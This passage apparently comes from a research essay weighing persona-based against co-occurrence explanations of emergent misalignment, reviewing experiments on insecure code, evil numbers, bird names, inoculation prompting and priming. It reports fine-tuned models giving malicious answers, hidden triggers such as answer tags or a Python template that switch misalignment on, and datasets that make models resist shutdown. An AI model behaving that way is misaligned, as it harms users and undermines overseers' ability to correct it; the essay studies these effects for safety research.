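Two other comparisons count against a simple link between harmful words in the training data and harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained "jailbroken" models, which comply with harmful requests, and found that they behaved very differently from the insecure-code models. If harmful words were enough, the jailbroken models should have become malicious at least as readily as the insecure-code models, which were trained on carefully cleaned Python. This comparison is loose, because a few harmful examples can be enough to jailbreak a model. OpenAI's researchers found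 that advice with subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than advice with obvious ones, although obviously bad advice presumably contains more alarming words.

The other dataset that caused misalignment in the original study, "evil numbers", fits the surface-statistical explanation much better. It consists of number sequences with negative associations, and a number like 666 has those associations because of the texts in which it appears. Training on numbers that GPT-4o produced with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), or with a similar but benign one, did not cause misalignment.

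But these controls changed both the numbers and the instructions given to the model that wrote them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait, and researchers have since shown this with plain number sequences. The evil numbers may therefore have carried traces of the instructions as well as their ordinary associations. If so, neither the concept-level nor the surface-statistical explanation would fully account for the result.

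### Training as evidence about a character

In its formal version, the persona selection model treats fine-tuning as inference about which character the assistant is. According to Marks and colleagues, the language model starts with a distribution over possible characters, and each training example shifts weight towards those who would have answered that way. If the examples contain unexplained security holes, the favoured characters include a malicious person, a saboteur and a generally sarcastic person. The language model still has a distribution over characters after training, so the assistant can behave differently from one conversation to the next.

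An example with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose the initial weight is 90 percent on careful programmers, 9 percent on careless ones and 1 percent on malicious ones, and that they leave a security hole in 1, 30 and 60 percent of their answers respectively. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the weight on malicious programmers from 1 to about 14 percent and the weight on careless ones from 9 to about 64 percent. After ten insecure answers, the weight on malicious programmers is about 99 percent.

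This also offers an explanation for the security-class control. When the user asks for insecure code, all three kinds of programmer would supply it about equally often, so the answer isn't evidence of which kind wrote it. Marks and colleagues compare training on such answers to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

The same arithmetic is hard to reconcile with the fact that many fine-tuned models still answer most questions normally. If ten examples make malice nearly certain, 6,000 should be more than enough. One possible explanation is that careless and malicious programmers write this particular code equally often. The examples would then rule out the careful programmer, but no number of them would change the original nine-to-one ratio between the other two. A malicious programmer may also well be pleasant in conversation,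 and gradient descent may not treat each example as a full piece of independent evidence. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they make the probabilistic model compatible with almost any rate of misalignment.

According to the first referee's summary of the paper, putting insecure-code examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, did not produce the effect. This is harder to explain with the persona selection model, because Marks and colleagues hold that information in the prompt is also evidence about the assistant. They use this idea to explain why a long prompt full of compliant answers can make an assistant comply with requests it would normally refuse. The evidence may have been too weak, since a prompt holds far fewer than 6,000 examples, but the persona selection model includes no estimate of how much would be enough.

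Some of the evidence they cite is hard to explain by direct co-occurrence. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An association between the words "Pangolin" and "German" would make the model more likely to mention German, not to write in it. A defender of explanations based on co-occurrence can still point out that, in pretraining text, statements that someone speaks German often precede German sentences.

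### Old bird names

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds. It began to answer unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this in the same way as the insecure-code result. Someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely than other people to be living in the nineteenth century, so the training shifts the model towards an assistant from that period.

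The surface-statistical explanation is at least as simple. Old bird names occur in old books, which also contain outdated spellings, prices and facts about the United States. Training on the names makes the model more likely to produce whatever else tends to occur in those books. No single book has to mention both the bird and the number of states, because the date of writing influences the words in all of them. Like the season in the month experiment, the date is both a latent variable that affects the counts and a legitimate concept.

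The result could still distinguish a single date variable from separate links between old bird names and various old topics. The United States had 38 states only between 1876 and 1889. If fine-tuning changed a single date variable, answers about presidents, inventions and wars should mostly agree on that period. If it formed separate links, the answers should mix decades, and some should stay in the present because modern bird guides and histories also mention the old names.

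Another experiment in that paper is easier to explain with direct counts. The researchers trained a model to respond like the protective Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model behaved like the murderous Terminator of the first film, which is set in that year. Marks and colleagues interpret this as persona selection, but film reviews and plot summaries must often mention 1984 alongside the killer robot.

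The paper also reports that training on harmless biographical details can lead a model to adopt a historical persona. Details of one person's life tend to appear together in biographies, so the surface-statistical explanation can easily account for this result too. A commenter on the persona selection essay suggested a version with invented people, which would let experimenters control how often details appear together. They could write documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and others about Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and the beach. After training the model to like the beach, they could check whether it also prefers John's other interests or Sam's, and how this changes with the number of documents about each person. If each of John's interests were in a separate document, the interests would no longer appear together, though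 each would still appear with his name.

The bird names also came up in the online exchange between one of the essay's three authors and the critic who said that Marks and colleagues could explain either outcome. The author argued that using outdated bird names is surely more correlated with being a nineteenth-century person than a twenty-first-century one, so nobody could have presented a failure to generalize as support for personas. On the insecure code, the author appealed to what is plausible "as an empirical fact about the pre-training distribution".

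This defence of the persona view relies on correlations in the pretraining text, as did the critic's reply. The critic argued that the internet is vastly larger than everything that survives from the nineteenth century, so obscure modern communities that enjoy old names might outweigh the original sources, but admitted that this was a stretch for birds. Neither side offered any counts, though they were disagreeing about how often certain kinds of author write certain kinds of text. A defender of co-occurrence structure would ask the same question.

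### The argument from surprise

Many people found emergent misalignment convincing evidence for concept-level explanations because they hadn't expected it. They reasoned roughly that insecure code and hatred of humanity have no visible connection in wording or topic, so associations between words can't explain why training on the first produced the second, and the model must have learned something deeper.

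In the *Peer Review File*, the first referee calls the generalization "very surprising", since the two behaviours "appear on the surface to be very different". The second referee was not surprised. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so the referee thought it natural that narrow training could undo refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusing harmful requests is different from volunteering harm in response to harmless ones. They seem right, and their results with jailbroken models support the distinction.

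The argument's weak step is inferring "no statistical connection" from "no visible connection". People who read a lot have a rough sense of which topics appear together, so their surprise is some evidence against a link through direct co-occurrence. But they have almost no sense of the structure of the whole table of co-occurrence counts. Few would have guessed, for example, that the representations of the months would still form a circle without the month–month counts.

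The second referee asked whether the pretraining data could explain how the misalignment spread. The researchers agreed this was a great question and left it for future work. Until someone counts how often the relevant associations appear in the corpus, surprise at the result can't show that they were absent.

A surprising result also gives the persona view less support than one its supporters had predicted. In the comment thread, the essay author describes having been sceptical of personas until emergent misalignment changed their mind. That's a sensible response to evidence, and it answers the charge that the authors chose a theory first and then looked for examples, but it isn't a prediction. Preregistering the 48 questions protected against a lucky choice of questions, but it wasn't a forecast derived from either explanation.

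Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured how well people predict such effects. They used an automated search to build datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. The datasets look like ordinary training data, but training on one causes one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. For example, one dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The search produced 6,575 datasets that raised the intended behaviour above its usual rate.

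Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and guessed which behaviour each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was right 86 percent of the time. The model did better partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the datasets caused. Always giving that answer would have been about as accurate as the researchers were. But 57 percent of the model's guesses also named the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21 percent for the researchers and 12.5 percent for chance.

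So training data can contain clues to its side effects that experts miss but a language model detects. Those clues could be statistical associations, which language models capture much better than people do, or concepts that the predicting model shares with the model being trained. The predicting model may also simply have been trained on text about emergent misalignment.

### Repeating the results

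Ye and colleagues also partly check the nineteenth-century result, since one of their eight behaviours was answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They found their datasets using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on them. Of the datasets aimed at the nineteenth century, 85 percent raised the behaviour in all five models, compared with 55 percent of those aimed at encouraging drunk driving. The effects were often modest, and the datasets came from a search, unlike the lists of birds behind the original result. Still, it seems easy to make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century with a small amount of training.

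Both explanations can account for this kind of transfer, because models trained on similar text should learn similar associations and similar concepts. The more surprising datasets transferred less well. Of the datasets whose effects were predicted by all three models that Ye and colleagues used as auditors, 84 percent transferred to all five other models, compared with 53 percent of those whose effects no auditor predicted. Some of the most surprising effects may therefore depend on peculiarities of the small model used in the search, which would make them poor evidence for concepts that language models share.

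Initial results in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a piece from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggest that the misalignment came instead from the training method, which used a constrained form of optimization. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training only a small set of added weights, and such a restricted update might be unable to change the code the model writes without changing much else. This can't be the whole explanation, because Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment when they trained all of the model's weights, as well as when they trained extremely small sets of added weights. The constraint could still affect how far the behaviour spreads.

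Some effects also fail to recur when researchers repeat the training on the same data. Ye and colleagues report this for some of their datasets and note that the bird-name researchers observed something similar. The pretraining text and what the model learned from it are the same in every run, so an effect that appears in only some runs must depend partly on something that varies between them, such as the order of the examples.

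## Experiments that keep the content and change the format or the prompt

Researchers can test what a fine-tuning update depends on by keeping the content of the training examples and changing their form. If the concept-level explanation is right, training on bad medical advice should do about as much damage when the advice appears inside a Python function as when it appears in a chat reply. Under a surface-statistical explanation, the form should matter a good deal, because code and conversation appear in different kinds of document.

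### Bad advice rewritten as code

Li and colleagues took three datasets that cause emergent misalignment and rewrote each in another format. In one example of bad medical advice, the assistant tells a user that starting an exercise routine or taking any supplement immediately disqualifies them from donating blood. The rewritten version is a programming task about data on a donor's exercise and supplements.

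Another dataset contains nothing harmful, yet training on it causes emergent misalignment. In it, the assistant professes strange tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the assistant writes a function called preferred_music_style() that returns the same sentence. The insecure code dataset was converted in the opposite direction, from code to advice. In one example, a user asks for a simple way to check web addresses, and the assistant recommends an insecure pattern and dismisses the fix as fussy.

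The fine-tuned models answered the chat questions from the original insecure-code study. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate for every model and dataset tested, by 52.5 percent on average.

It isn't entirely clear which change of format lowered the rate of misalignment. The paper's introduction says that advice-style data cause much more misalignment than code-style data, which would mean that insecure code does more damage when rewritten as advice. But the results caption says that rates dropped when the format changed from advice to code "and vice versa". If advice always does more damage, it is probably because the test questions, like the advice, are in chat form. If rewriting weakens the effect in both directions, it may have produced poorer training data.

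Either way, the effect fell by about half when the format changed, so it depends partly, but not entirely, on format. A concept independent of format wouldn't have lost that much of its effect.

The rewriting also changes the content. Someone who gives a patient false advice misleads the person who asked, while a false rule in a donor-screening program could be an honest mistake about the requirements, and it harms somebody outside the conversation. It is hard to hold the content fixed when part of it is what the speaker is doing to the listener.

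Response length is a purer case of form, and it also matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning made it possible to misalign and realign models repeatedly.

### Requests close to the training data

Li and colleagues also asked whether similarity to the training data predicts where the harm appears. They sampled 2,000 requests that people had sent to a public chatbot site and kept the 822 that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they ran the original chat model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its activations into a single point, μ. The distance of a new request with activation h is then

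d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where cos is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. After fine-tuning, a judge model scored each answer for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer requests got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. Before fine-tuning, the same models averaged only −0.07, so the pattern isn't just due to some requests getting harmful answers from any model.

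That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The researchers sorted requests into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the noise in individual answers. They also report the best layer for each model, though the pattern holds across many layers. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, the closer requests were also more open-ended, which leaves more freedom to say something terrible. The result also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, the correlation changes sign for the Gemma model trained on insecure code, because that distance mostly measures how large the activations are.

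A more serious problem is that both explanations predict the result, as they would for any similarity measured inside the model. Li and colleagues measured distance in a space that pretraining had already organized, so their success in predicting harm can't show what organized it. One of their models is from the Olmo family, whose developers publish its pretraining text, so someone could repeat the analysis with distances computed from that text instead.

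The result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the model entirely to an evil character. Marks and colleagues don't claim this, since they propose a distribution over characters, but they would need to explain why the malicious characters appear more often when prompts resemble the training data.

### Directions from different formats

Soligo et al. found that models trained on different harmful datasets converge on one direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues suspected this convergence came from the datasets' shared format, so they extracted directions from models trained on other formats and compared them by cosine similarity.

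| Model | Training data compared | Formats | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial | both advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical and insecure code | advice and code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial and insecure code | advice and code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical and aesthetic | both conversation | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical and medical rewritten as code | advice and code | 0.46 |
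| Qwen | medical and aesthetic rewritten as code | advice and code | −0.12 |

The Qwen rows are the most informative. Bad medical advice and a liking for recorder solos have almost nothing in common except that both are expressed in conversation, yet their directions are nearly the same. The directions for the same medical content in two formats are much less similar, at 0.46. That is still a substantial overlap, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0, so something about the medical content does carry over from advice to code.

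Low similarities are also easier to get by chance than high ones. Researchers compute these directions from averages over a model's answers, so if a model trained on code gives few misaligned answers, the average is noisy, and noise alone pushes the similarity towards 0.

The ablation result is harder to attribute to noise. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, as the convergence claim predicts. Removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28 percent. A direction made of noise should have had very little effect when removed, so this one presumably includes something that had been holding back harmful answers in conversation. Nobody has established what that is, and the result comes from one model and one pair of datasets. It still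 refutes the claim that removing any misalignment direction will reduce misalignment in any misaligned model. The result is consistent with either several concepts, each tied to certain formats, or a patchwork of associations.

### Models told to be evil

Li and colleagues reasoned that if fine-tuning installs an evil persona, fine-tuned models should behave like models that are only prompted to misbehave. They compared the two using four models and the unfiltered set of 2,000 requests. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the models fine-tuned on insecure code, −0.08 for the original models with a system prompt telling them to be evil, and +0.43 for the original models with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

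The comparison is too weak to support that claim. The distances are measured from the insecure-code dataset, which the prompted models never saw, so there was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on it. A fairer comparison would measure each prompted model's distance from the eight examples in its own prompt. The averages also hide large differences between models. With the evil system prompt, the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Fine-tuned Olmo scored −0.65, so in Olmo the prompt reproduced the pattern that is supposed to distinguish fine-tuning.

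### Random words at the end of a question

The last of these experiments changed the test questions rather than the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each of the eight standard questions in 200 different ways, and sampled 30 answers to each version. The questions still meant essentially the same thing, but the average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

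Some of that is probably chance. If 30 percent of answers score about 90 and the rest about 0, averages of 30 such answers have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Among 200 of these averages, the highest and lowest will typically differ by around 40 points, even if the random tokens have no effect. If "spread" here means the gap between the highest and the lowest, chance could account for much of it.

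It can't account for all of the variation, because the researchers could predict part of it. Distance from the training data barely predicted it, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. The usual misalignment direction worked well for one model and not at all for another. The researchers succeeded with a new direction v, which they fitted on the 822 requests so that (x − μ)·v came as close as possible to the harm score of a request with activation x. On the altered questions, which weren't used in the fitting, its predictions correlated with harm at 0.53 to 0.75. For paraphrases the correlations were 0.33 to 0.42.

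A stray token shouldn't affect a variable that represents only the speaker's ill will, so the result fits poorly with the simplest concept-level explanation. It doesn't much support the surface-statistical explanation either, unless someone can explain which tokens should increase harm and why. Li and colleagues argue against general directions, but they predicted harm using a single direction. They fitted it separately for each fine-tuned model, so it may differ between models. Within one model, though, it predicted harm across hundreds of unrelated requests and some nonsense prompts, which is roughly what a concept-level explanation would suggest looking for.

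### Is format evidence about the speaker?

Defenders of the persona explanation can account for the format results. A person who tells a patient something false in conversation is probably careless or cruel, while a decent programmer may write a faulty program after misreading the requirements. The code version is therefore weaker evidence of malice, and by the same Bayesian reasoning as before, it raises the probability of malicious characters less.

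This is plausible, but it explains a number that was already known. It is useful beyond that only if it predicts something new, which it seems to do. If format matters only as evidence about the speaker, then format changes that give no such evidence should make no difference. Fine-tuning on the same bad advice should generalize equally far whether the advice appears in a chat message, an email, or a text field of a data file.

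The two explanations also predict different results when the test questions look like programming tasks. If the code version is weak evidence of malice, a model trained on it should be only mildly misaligned on all questions, including these. If the update is tied to the format, the model should be more misaligned on these questions than on others. The comparison by Li and colleagues used ordinary chat questions, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

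Other experiments come close to deciding between the two explanations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mix, the models looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. When a system prompt told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time.

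A dataset of recipes where only the fish dishes contained poison had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained with 20 percent poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The security-class control also needs a correction, because GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

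Mixing in good data might have taught these models when to give misaligned answers and when not to. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, removed that possibility by training only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. Three open models gave misaligned answers at most 1 percent of the time without the instruction and 12.2 to 22.8 percent of the time with it. The separation was much weaker for risky financial advice, with 6 to 16 percent of answers misaligned even without the instruction.

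Saxena also reworded the instruction, and Qwen's rate fell from 21.8 to about 10 or 11 percent. Saxena takes this as proof that the model responds to meaning rather than to surface form, but the same two tags still appear in the reworded instructions. In a companion experiment, the trigger was a phrase about something looking like a duck, and every variant that worked kept the word "duck". A rewording that shares no distinctive words with the original would be a much better test.

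Formatting instructions reveal very little about anyone's character, so these results go against the view that format matters only as evidence about the speaker. Persona theorists can respond by appealing to "conditional personas", a phrase Dubiński and colleagues use themselves. On this account, the model has learned that the assistant is malicious when the prompt looks a certain way and harmless otherwise. This fits the results, because the Python format brings back broad misalignment and not just more bad code. A concept might well determine what spreads, while surface cues determine when it appears. But if any regularity in the prompt can select the persona, the theory no longer predicts which changes of format will matter.

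### Same task or same topic

In the code experiments, "format" covers at least the look of the text and the task the model is doing. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the task and kept everything as conversation. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one), fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model on all 12.

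Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical text. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the assistant tells someone what to do.

The spread of harm beyond medicine is evidence against an explanation based on direct counts of which words appear together, at least if the words counted are topic words. "Dose" and "symptom" appear together far more often than either appears with "portfolio", so that explanation predicts that the harm would stay within medicine. A subtler statistical explanation is still possible, because tasks have their own stock phrases ("should I", "teach me how") that appear in every topic. Under its original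 title, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, the paper attributed the spread to shared "underlying functional structure", which is compatible with both concept-level and statistical explanations.

Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for harm. A model has more opportunity to recommend something dangerous when advising a person who is fed up with her husband than when checking a grandmother's rules for cooking steak. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room 240 prompts left for harm, and found that prompts with more room got more misaligned answers. They balanced the ratings across the four tasks in that set, so differences in room for harm are unlikely to explain the whole effect of task.

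To control everything, they also built an artificial language and pretrained a small model on it. In this language, a topic is a set of "steps" and a rule for which step tends to follow which. Each step can appear as several strings of tokens, much as one idea can be phrased in several ways. A task determines which step from the prompt the model should return as its answer. Every task has two possible answers, such as the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned.

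Here the topic is, by construction, a pattern of co-occurrence, yet the misaligned answer still spread mainly by task. This result nearly separates the two explanations, but every prompt starts with a label for its task, so prompts with the same task share a surface cue as well as a rule. Giving one rule two unrelated labels, and training only on prompts with one of them, would show whether the update follows the rule or the label.

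In the artificial language, misalignment also spread further for tasks the model had learned well, though only six tasks were compared. When all of the pretraining examples gave the misaligned answer, instead of about a third, spread to other topics rose from about 7 to 15 percent for the hardest task and hardly changed for the easiest.

Another of their experiments separates the training text from the training signal. A student model learned to match a misaligned teacher's next-token probabilities on text written by either the teacher or a different model. When the teacher had learned to be a harmful medical tutor, the student gave misaligned answers about 52 percent of the time, whichever model had written the text. When the teacher had learned to write harmful sports summaries, the student did so 13 to 16 percent of the time. So the words in the fine-tuning data can't by themselves explain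 how updates spread.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the harmful answers in the training data unchanged and adds a prompt that asks for them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example during training, then tested the model without it. The model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. The same prompt also worked for the dataset of strange aesthetic tastes, where the answers contain little if any malice.

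Their concept-level explanation is that the model perceives ill intent in the training data and the prompt explains it away. More generally, a prompt that already makes a behaviour likely leaves less for training to change, as the requests in the security-class control may have done. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, supports this by showing that prompts that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards.

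Tan and colleagues tested whether the prompt's meaning mattered. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code protected the model, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string.

They also tested an arbitrary association. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". Then they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of the two sentences as the prompt. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals. The name Bob has no special connection with Spanish, so the prompt only needs to make the behaviour more likely, and an arbitrary learned association can do that. Inoculation is therefore weaker evidence for concept-level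 explanations than it seems when it is described as explaining away malice.

The expectation explanation also has a gap. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit either bad advice or broad misalignment from a model before training, possibly because the model refuses. If such prompts protect the model anyway, it can't be because it was already behaving badly. The prompts might still make the harmful answers more likely, but not likely enough to appear. Researchers could check this by measuring the probability of the training answers directly.

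### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) credits another explanation to Riché and Warncke (2026). The model may have learned to misbehave when the training prompt is present, as Saxena's models did with their tags, so the misbehavior would be suppressed when researchers test it without the prompt. Any fixed prompt could have this effect, whatever it means, and it would suppress good traits along with bad ones.

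Riché and Warncke looked for this effect in seven setups and found it in most of them, to varying degrees. When they trained a model to give playful answers in French, with a prompt that asked only for playfulness, it lost much of the French as well. Prompts unrelated to either trait also suppressed them. Using thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt restored most of the French, as one would expect if the fixed wording had been acting as a switch.

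In the insecure-code setup, rephrasing the prompt removed the protection against emergent misalignment. If the protection came from the prompt's meaning, prompts with the same meaning should have preserved it. However, the researchers point out that rephrasing may also weaken genuine inoculation. They used fairly small models and one training run per condition, and in the setup with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing. They believe that inoculation is real when it works well, and that tying behaviour to the prompt accounts for part of the measured effect.

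The placebo is the best evidence against the surface-statistical explanation. It was a fixed prompt, present in training and absent from the test, so under that explanation it should also have protected the model, but it did not protect GPT-4.1. Small open models seem to tie behaviour to arbitrary prompts more readily, though nobody has run the same comparison across a range of model sizes.

Prompts that differ in meaning from the training prompt can still bring a trained behaviour back, which counts against the idea that the behaviour is tied to the prompt's meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" can make an inoculated model misaligned again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that match Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models hardly ever claimed to be Hitler without a system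 prompt, but they nearly always did with the training prompt. They also did so at a substantial rate with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate reached 90 percent in some models and stayed at zero in others.

An instruction and its opposite can both bring out the behaviour, which suggests that the model responds to the words in the prompt rather than to what the prompt asks for, but this doesn't happen in every experiment. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person of the twentieth century, only very similar prompts revived the persona. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers to trivia questions that it had written itself, the opposite prompt had no effect, although the exact training prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time. The training set also matters. *Don't Inoculate Everything*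 (2026) adds a small set of clean examples under varied prompts that don't ask for the bad behaviour, and reports less leakage, although the behaviour still appears when a prompt asks for it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting which prompts will revive a suppressed behaviour in Qwen models. The first uses the similarity between the texts of the new prompt and the inoculation prompt, measured with a separate embedding model. The second uses the similarity between the activations that the new prompt produces and those from the inoculated training examples. For emergent misalignment, text similarity had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.67 with the rate of revival, while activation similarity had correlations of 0.77 and 0.89. For a habit of writing in capitals, text similarity had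 weak negative correlations (−0.19 and −0.24), while activation similarity had correlations of 0.90 and 0.92.

So the similarity between two sentences, as measured by an outside model, doesn't determine which prompts trigger the behaviour, which rules out a crude surface explanation. But Kwon and colleagues took the activations from the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning could have moved the effective triggers closer together. Making the same comparison in the model before fine-tuning would show whether pretraining had already placed the representation of "You write secure code" near that of a request for malice.

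## Measurements before training that forecast how far it will spread

A quantity measured before fine-tuning can't be an effect of fine-tuning, so if it forecasts how far an update spreads, it may show what the spread depends on. Kwon and colleagues could not rule out that fine-tuning had produced their activation similarities, because they took the activations from models they had already fine-tuned.

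A quantity can forecast how far an update spreads without causing the spread. If updates spread further when they involve common words, and common words also have clearer internal representations, then clarity would forecast the spread even if it caused none of it. Researchers therefore have to control for rival quantities such as word frequency. The quantity also has to support one explanation over the other. Li and colleagues forecast harm quite well from activation distances in the original model, but both explanations predict that result.

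### One unusual word

After a language model learns a story in which vermilion is the colour of joy, it may start to describe sand and polluted water as vermilion. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this "priming", a term from psychology, and look for ways to predict it.

They used Gemini, a Google model, to generate 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. The keywords came from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods), with three per theme. Each keyword had 110 texts, which ranged from plain facts through fantastical stories to words in random order. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, by putting it in place of one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training. Then they gave the model openings on the same theme, such as a sentence about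 the usual colour of sand, and measured how likely the keyword was to come next. The priming score of a text is

S = average over openings T of [P_after(keyword | T) / P_before(keyword | T)]

A score of 1 means no change on average, and a score of 100 means that the keyword became a hundred times as likely.

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements available before training, including the text's length and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave the keyword in the context of the text. Texts primed the model when that probability was below about 0.001, and did so very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM-2, three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce it.

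The score is a ratio, so it can rise much higher for rare words. A word with a probability of 0.00001 can become 100,000 times as likely, while a word with a probability of 0.1 can become only ten times as likely. This difference can't explain the forecast, because the relationship appears within individual keywords. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test openings and the same starting model, so their scores have the same denominators.

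The spread mostly stayed within the theme. When the openings were about countries or jobs, a colour word became only slightly more likely. Within the theme, the effect reached questions about skin, sand and water, which have little in common except that the answer is a colour. That seems to be a concept-level effect, but only a single word spread, which looks more like a surface-statistical one.

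The simple readout model from the earlier discussion of co-occurrence produces this mixture. Let h be the model's activation at the end of the training text, just before the keyword, and h′ its activation at the end of some other opening. Each word in the vocabulary has its own list of output weights, and training changes only those. One step then changes the keyword's score after the other opening by

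Δf = η(1 − p)(h·h′)

where η is the step size and p is the keyword's probability in the training text. "Vermilion" therefore becomes more likely after any opening whose activation resembles h. Openings that ask for a colour resemble one another because similar words follow them in the pretraining text. A defender of co-occurrence structure can call this a shared context, and a defender of concepts can call it a variable for "a colour comes next".

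The same model predicts that the scores of other colour words fall slightly after those openings. If training instead changed an internal variable in the earlier layers, perhaps one for unusual reds, then "crimson" and "scarlet" should become more likely along with "vermilion". The priming score tracks only the keyword, and Sun and colleagues leave synonyms to future work. Measuring the probability of "crimson" would take little compute and would show whether the update changed more than a preference for one output word, though not whether the variable came from co-occurrence counts.

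### Surprise and the size of the update

Surprising texts may cause more priming just because the model has to change more to learn them. The formula shows how this could happen. The first training step is almost the same size for every unlikely word, because the error, 1 − p, is 0.9 for a word with probability 0.1 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001. The difference builds up over later steps, because the error stays close to 1 until the word has become fairly likely. To reach a probability of one half, the first word's log-odds have to rise by about 2.2 and the second's by about 11.5. In the readout model, the weights for the second word therefore move about five times as far.

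If every update affects other colour questions in proportion to its size, surprising texts will prime more whether the update spreads through a concept or through word associations. Keyword probability would then forecast how much the update spreads but not where, and only where it spreads could distinguish the two explanations.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this account. They compared how much more likely a keyword became in its own text during the first five training steps with how much it primed. The two rose together in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and the strength of the link differed between PaLM-2 and its instruction-tuned version. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism. Their test doesn't rule out the size account, because a change in one word's probability is only a rough guide to how far the weights have moved. Measuring the total change in the weights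 for each text would be more direct.

They also had Gemini rewrite the 48 texts that had primed the most so that related words led up to the keyword, which made the keyword much more probable. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". Priming fell by a median of 75 percent in PaLM-2 and about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama, though the models still learned the original claims.

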